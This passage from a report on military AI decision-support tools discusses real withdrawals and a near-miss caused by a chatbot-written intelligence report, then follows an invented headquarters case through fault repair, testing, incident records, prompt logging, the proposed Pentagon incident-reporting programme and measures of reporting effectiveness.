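There appears to be no adequate public record of a military decision-support tool being withdrawn or restricted because of measured poor performance. The 2003 restrictions on Patriot are well documented, but Patriot is a weapon system. The closest recent cases either had other causes or have too few public details.

In early 2026 the Army suspended VECTOR, a tool that a non-commissioned officer had built to help soldiers write evaluations and prepare for promotion boards. According to DefenseScoop's *Meet VECTOR*, it disappeared within days of a message advertising it. An Army spokesperson said it was under a "compliance review" and had no official approval, but the Army did not say that the tool's output was bad.

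A much larger withdrawal followed a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over how Anthropic's Claude models could be used. Poor performance was not the stated reason. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that Anthropic objected to the use of Claude for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted it for all lawful uses. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation on 25 September 2026, although a California judge had sided with Anthropic on broader restrictions.

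The case still shows how hard it can be to remove a model. Maven had prompts and workflows built with Claude, so Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software, according to a source cited in Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*. On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a six-month deadline. The Pentagon missed it, according to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"*, citing the BBC. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described a fast-tracked move to other models. The department confirmed that it had stopped using Anthropic's products eight months after the designation. A headquarters whose workflows all depend on one model should therefore test a second model before it needs one.

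In spring 2026, an analyst used a chatbot to write an intelligence report falsely stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Troops were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials discovered the mistake, according to CNN's sources as relayed in The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* adds that it was unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or the government's own. Without knowing which tool it was, outsiders cannot tell whether the military restricted it. The Pentagon declined to comment on specific intelligence reports.

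Armed forces may well have withdrawn poor tools without announcing it, so nobody can estimate from the public record how often this happens or how well the steps above work in practice.

### The invented case: restart under full review

On the evening of 15 March, the readiness engineer repairs the shared name-matching step so that it accepts only an exact unit code. If a unit's code is missing, the workflow writes nothing for that unit, shows staff which code is missing and keeps retrying until 06:30. If the code is still missing then, staff write the summary by hand.

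The fuel engineer had no part in this repair, so he chooses the tests. He takes saved data from 12 nights and removes the codes of different units to create 149 test cases across the three workflows. On 16 March the step handles all 149 correctly, but 4 of the 100 ordinary test cases fail because the repair rejects valid unit codes that contain a space. The readiness engineer corrects this, and the fuel engineer reruns both sets of tests. On 17 March they all pass.

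The 149 clean tests put the upper limit for summaries that describe the wrong unit at about one in 1,000, or somewhat more because many of the tests come from the same nights. At one in 1,000, the readiness workflow would produce one such summary every 25 days, compared with two a day before the repair.

The trial runs take place on the morning of 18 March. Five codes are late, so the workflows hold the five corresponding summaries. Reviewers check the other 95 summaries and the day's convoy list and find no errors. The three functional owners accept the remaining risk in writing.

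The data and AI office approves the restart that afternoon, on two conditions. The fuel engineer has to remove the line he added to his prompt, so that only one change goes into service. For 12 days, reviewers also have to count the key records for every summary. About five codes a day are late across the readiness and fuel workflows, so staff should see about 60 real cases. The database team offers to load the codes first again, but the office asks it to wait until the 12 days are over, because otherwise staff would see few late codes.

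All three workflows restart on 19 March. Full review of the 100 daily readiness and fuel summaries takes 25 staff hours at 15 minutes each, half as long as writing them by hand. By 30 March, 61 codes have been late, and the workflows have held the summary every time. Reviewers have found two small counting errors, which go into the weekly list. The office ends the full review, has the inspector check 10 readiness summaries a day for another month, and closes the escalation.

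## Keeping the record and sharing the lesson

When the data and AI office closes the escalation on 30 March, the evidence from the invented case is scattered. The analyst's report is in one folder, the test results are on two engineers' computers, and the reasons for the overnight pause are mostly in people's memories. Staff officers change posts every few years, so before long nobody may know why the workflow doesn't write a summary without a unit code. A new engineer could remove that rule to get summaries out earlier and bring the fault back.

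### What the incident record contains

The functional owner opens an incident record as soon as a fault meets an escalation trigger, and everyone involved adds entries as they work. Minor faults need only a line in the weekly list.

| Field | What to enter | The invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Original report | The user's own words and the time | 14 March, 07:55: summary RS-0314-22 gives 78%, the records give 61% |
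| Inputs and versions | Source records, prompt, workflow version, model version | Version 3.2 and its model, the saved 05:30 input, database copies from 5 March onward |
| Timeline | When the fault began, when someone noticed it, and each later step | Began 5 March, noticed 14 March, repaired 15 March, restarted 19 March |
| People notified | Posts and times | Planners 08:15, data and AI office 08:35, fuel and convoy owners by 15:45 |
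| Decisions | Who decided, when and why | Head of section, 08:15: hold all 40 summaries, cause unknown. 18:00: hold only those with missing codes, which saves 19 staff hours a day |
| Affected outputs | Wrong outputs, and decisions that relied on them | 18 of 360 readiness summaries, 27 of 540 fuel summaries, three planning decisions, all corrected in time |
| Cause and confidence | Confirmed, probable or unknown, with the evidence | Confirmed: the name-matching step accepted a similar name when a code was missing |
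| Repair | What changed, and where | Exact codes only, in all three workflows |
| Test results | Every set of tests, including failures | 16 March: 149 of 149 missing-code cases, 96 of 100 ordinary cases. 17 March: all 249 |
| Remaining risk | An estimate, its weak points, and who accepts it | At most about one wrong-unit summary in 1,000, or somewhat more because tests shared nights. Three functional owners accept it |
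| Closing authority | Who closed the case, when, and what is unfinished | Data and AI office, 30 March. Database team to load codes first by 10 April |

The timeline needs separate entries for when the fault began and when it was discovered, because the gap, nine days in this case, shows how many outputs to search. Notification times also matter long afterwards, as the conflicting official accounts of the 6 June 1980 missile warning show.

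People should write down the reasons for a decision when they make it. Later readers will know that only about two readiness summaries a day were wrong, so holding all 40 may look excessive to them unless the record shows that nobody knew at 08:15 which ones were safe.

A cause counts as confirmed if the owners reproduced the fault and then made it disappear by changing only the suspected condition. Explanations that turned out to be wrong should stay in the record, with a dated correction underneath. That includes the engineer's early suspicion of his new prompt, since another engineer could easily make the same mistake.

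### Logging prompts without exposing them

The record can include only what the workflow saved before anyone suspected a fault. The sample code in USAREUR-AF's TM-40H logs the workflow and run numbers, the unit and date requested, the number of source records, the result of the automated checks, the running time and any error message. It leaves out prompts and outputs. This is a reasonable precaution, because an intruder who read six months of prompts would learn which units were short of vehicles and when.

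But an investigator would learn little from such a log in the invented case. The entry for the bad run would list Unit 22 and a pass in the automated checks, with no error. The only clue would be that it listed 50 source records, although Unit 22 has 100 vehicles.

A few more fields would make the ordinary log much more useful without exposing any prompts. If it had listed the unit codes in the retrieved records, the mismatch would have been visible after the first bad run. It could also hold a hash of each prompt. A hash is a short code calculated from the prompt's text, and it changes if anyone alters the prompt, so an investigator could check that a saved prompt is the original. The engineer should also look at the error messages, because some software copies the data it failed to process into them.

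The full text can go into a separate, protected store. The periods below are suggestions, subject to records law.

| Information | Where it goes | Who may read it | How long to keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions, unit codes, record counts, check results, hashes | Ordinary monitoring log | Engineers and both owners | Two years |
| Full prompts, retrieved records, the model's original text | Protected store, on a system cleared for the data | Both owners and named investigators, for a numbered incident only | 180 days |
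| Files from an incident | Protected archive | Investigators and the central governance authority | At least two years, or until any inquiry ends |

The workflow's account should be able to add files to the protected store but not read, change or delete them. To open a file, an investigator enters the incident number and a second person approves the request. At night the duty officer can approve it. The system keeps a list of who opened each file, and someone from outside the team checks that list every month.

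Prompts need to be kept for longer than a fault is likely to stay hidden. If 1% of summaries are wrong and an inspector checks two a day, there is about a 16% chance that he finds no error in 90 days. If prompts are deleted after 90 days, the earliest evidence would then start to disappear. Keeping them for 180 days lowers the chance that he finds no error in time to about 3%. Disk space is not an obstacle, because at 20 kilobytes per run, 40 runs a day would take up about 144 megabytes in 180 days.

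A headquarters that cannot protect such a store should keep less. It could save only the record numbers and rebuild the prompt from the database's history when needed. This works if the database keeps its history long enough, but in the invented case it kept only ten days.

The supplier may also have a copy. TM-40H warns that a model service may retain or log prompts, depending on its configuration. Before the workflow enters service, the functional owner should find out what the supplier keeps. That copy could help an investigation, but it could also be a leak that nobody at the headquarters knows about.

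### The Pentagon's planned incident repository

Other headquarters can learn from a record only if they can find it. In November 2023 the Pentagon announced an AI Incident Repository, a collection of incidents and failures that developers could study. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon developing repository to document when AI goes wrong* (2023), the repository was one of about 70 items on the Responsible AI Toolkit's list of tools, but staff could not use it yet because it was still in development, as was guidance on responding to incidents. In the meantime, the toolkit linked to a public database of AI incidents, but cases such as autonomous vehicles hitting pedestrians are of limited use to someone whose workflow has confused two battalions.

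There appears to be no public announcement that the repository has opened. CDAO, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, launched a generative AI version of the toolkit in December 2024, and CSET still described the process for documenting harms as under development in 2025. The repository may exist on an internal network, but Brown (2026) wrote in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed For DOD*, an article from the law firm Wiley Rein, that no federal programme comprehensively monitors AI incidents.

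Section 1501 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, in the draft of May 2026, would have the defence secretary set up a central programme for reporting and analysing AI incidents. A designated official would decide whether each incident should be handled locally, by the programme that runs the system, or across the department. For department-wide cases, the official would require a written plan and proof that any measures in it are in place before use of the system could continue. The central programme would also need a way to get logs and model information quickly.

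The draft's broad definition of an incident covers unintended harm, operation outside approved limits, and a serious loss of performance in real use. It also covers behaviour that could foreseeably have caused significant harm, so many near misses would count. The invented case would probably qualify, since 5% of the summaries described the wrong unit and planners relied on three of them. But the draft requires only "prompt" reporting, sets no deadline in hours, and does not specify what a report must contain or how long to keep the evidence.

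The programme was not law as of mid-November, and its wording may have changed since May. MeriTalk listed it among the provisions the House committee approved in June. The House passed the bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), but a vote to take up the Senate's bill had failed eight days earlier. In mid-November Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final version, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

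An earlier law covers part of the subject. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* describes Section 1513, a framework of security standards for AI that the Pentagon buys. Its topics include incident reporting, tampering and theft. A name-matching error involves neither tampering nor theft, so the framework probably would not bring such an error to anyone's attention.

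A repository can only record faults that someone notices, so it also depends on staff monitoring their systems after release. GAO surveyed ten officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor theirs after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten officials are too few to represent the department, and some of the projects were at an early stage.

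### Comparison with mishap and safety reporting

Armed forces have long had systems for reporting accidents. An AI programme could copy much from them, but their definitions of an accident would exclude many incorrect AI summaries.

| System | What staff must report | Near misses | Protection for people who report |
|---|---|---|---|
| House proposal for AI incidents | Harm, operation outside approved limits, serious loss of performance | Included if significant harm was foreseeable | No retaliation for a good-faith report alone |
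| US military mishap reporting | Deaths, injuries and damage above set limits | Mostly in separate hazard reports | Safety investigators can promise some witnesses confidentiality |
| UK safety-occurrence rules | All safety occurrences involving defence staff, visitors, sites or equipment | Included | Leaders should make staff confident to speak up |

The US military classifies mishaps largely by injury and the cost of damage. This works for a crashed aircraft, but a false readiness figure might waste 200 staff hours without injuring anyone or damaging equipment. A headquarters could instead grade AI incidents by the decisions they affected.

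The US military also generally keeps safety investigations, which are meant to prevent future accidents, separate from legal or disciplinary ones. A witness may be more willing to admit a mistake to an investigator who cannot use it against them. An AI incident could need the same separation if a reviewer approved a false summary without reading it. The technical lesson can go into the shared record while a commander deals with the reviewer's conduct separately.

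The British rules are closer to what a workflow needs. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Volume 2 Element 10* (2023) requires staff to report and record all safety occurrences, including unsafe conditions and near misses. Defence organisations should also look for the root cause, consider whether similar occurrences have happened or could happen, and keep evidence of whether the correction worked. They should share lessons across the wider defence safety community where relevant. A false readiness figure would fall under these rules if it put people at risk, for example if it led to a truck being sent out with faulty brakes, but might not if it only delayed a delivery.

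### What can be shared, and with whom

Classification is often the first obstacle to sharing the lesson. An incident record usually contains samples of the data involved, so it needs at least the same protection as those data, and engineers who run similar workflows on a less secure system cannot read it. The authority can write a separate notice for the widest audience that needs it and leave the data in the protected record. Under the House proposal, the annual report to Congress would likewise be unclassified but could have a classified annex.

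A notice about the false report on a Chinese ship in spring 2026 could leave out sensitive details such as the ship, the region and the intelligence source. According to CNN's sources, as relayed by The Daily Beast, the chatbot had combined public information with secret signals intelligence, and the analyst then used AI again to turn its answer into a report. The notice could still warn analysts that a second AI step had made an unsupported claim look like a finished report, and tell them to check the original intelligence before passing on such a claim.

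A notice can also leave out too much. For example, "An AI summary contained an error, so staff should take care" gives the reader nothing specific to do. Before sending a notice, the author can show it to an engineer from another unit and ask what they would check. If the engineer cannot name a specific test, the notice needs more detail.

Brown expects that contractors may hesitate to share unfinished models with the government if vulnerabilities in them must be broadly reported. To tell whether a problem affects them, most users need to know the product's name, the version and the behaviour to look for, but not how the model works inside. The contract can give the authority the right to share those three facts with other government users.

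People who fear blame may leave their mistakes out of the record. The House proposal protects a person who reports in good faith from punishment "on the basis of that report alone", but Brown points out that this may reassure contractors less than they hope. A company could still face consequences for the fault it reported. That seems fair, since a supplier should not escape responsibility for a serious defect by reporting it. However, the company's lawyers may then delay its reports. A contract could treat prompt disclosure as a reason for a smaller penalty.

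The notice shared inside a headquarters can omit both names and posts. Under TM-40H, the workflow stores a reviewer's identification number instead of a name, but anyone with access to the personnel directory can match the two. In a small section, even "the night reviewer" may identify one person.

### Measuring whether the procedure works

TM-40H has alerts for failed runs, slow answers and summaries left unreviewed for more than 48 hours. None covers a late notice or an overdue repair, so a headquarters needs its own measures for these.

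| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to notification | Time from the user's report to the notice to the authority, both the median and the longest | Staff may log the user's report late |
| Share of reports from users | Reports from users, divided by all reports, including those from software and inspectors | It also rises if the automated checks stop working |
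| Recurrence | Share of closed faults that return within 90 days | Staff may record a returning fault as a new one |
| Overdue actions | Number of agreed actions past their due date, and the age of the oldest | Owners may keep moving the date |
| Cases reopened | Share of closed cases that the authority opens again | Zero may mean that nobody looked again |

The longest time to notification matters because a median can hide a serious delay. If four notices take less than an hour and the fifth takes three days, the median is still under an hour.

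The number of reports is harder to interpret because it depends on how many errors the workflow makes, how many of them staff notice, and how many of those they report. Suppose a workflow makes 200 errors in three months, and staff notice half of them and report 7% of those. The headquarters gets 7 reports. In the next three months the workflow makes only 100 errors, but staff notice 60% of them and report half of those. The headquarters now gets 30 reports, more than four times as many, even though the number of errors has halved.

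The headquarters can check whether a rise in reports is good news by comparing it with the error rate in a random sample of outputs. If the error rate is steady or falling, staff are probably reporting more of what they see. If it is also rising, the workflow is probably getting worse. Small changes may be due to chance, since a headquarters that averages 7 reports a quarter will get 12 or more about once in 20 quarters even if nothing has changed.

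A commander who demands fewer reports will probably get them, because staff can stop reporting much faster than an engineer can improve a workflow. Congress could create the same pressure through the House proposal, which would require annual figures on the number of reports from 2027 to 2031. A rise in the first years would be a poor reason to criticise the department.

### The invented case: a notice and a reopened file

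On 1 April the data and AI office sends a notice to its own sections and to eleven other headquarters. The office contacted the known owners directly in March, but waited until the repair was proven before describing the fault more widely.

> Some workflows choose records by unit code and, if the code is missing, use the record with the closest unit name. The result is an accurate summary of the wrong unit, and the usual automated checks may pass it. To test for this, remove one unit's code in an isolated copy and run the workflow. It should stop and report the missing code. If it writes a summary instead, hold its output, search earlier runs for missing codes and call this office.

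The notice contains no unit names, readiness figures or dates, and a security officer approves it in half an hour. Two of the other headquarters find the same step in their own workflows, and one of them discovers six wrong ammunition summaries.

On 8 April, a training section at the fictional headquarters runs the test on its February copy of the fuel workflow. Nobody had entered the copy in the register, and it still has the old name-matching step. The office reopens the case, has the copy switched off and confirms that staff used its summaries only in lessons. It closes the case again on 10 April. The database team finishes its change on 24 April, two weeks late, so the action counts as overdue.

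From April to June, staff file 24 reports about the readiness workflow, up from 6 from January to March. The inspector finds 5 errors in 422 randomly chosen summaries (1.2%), compared with 4 in 154 (2.6%) before the restart. These samples are too small to prove that the error rate has fallen, but they give no sign that it has risen. Most of the extra reports probably come from reviewers who used to correct figures without telling anyone.
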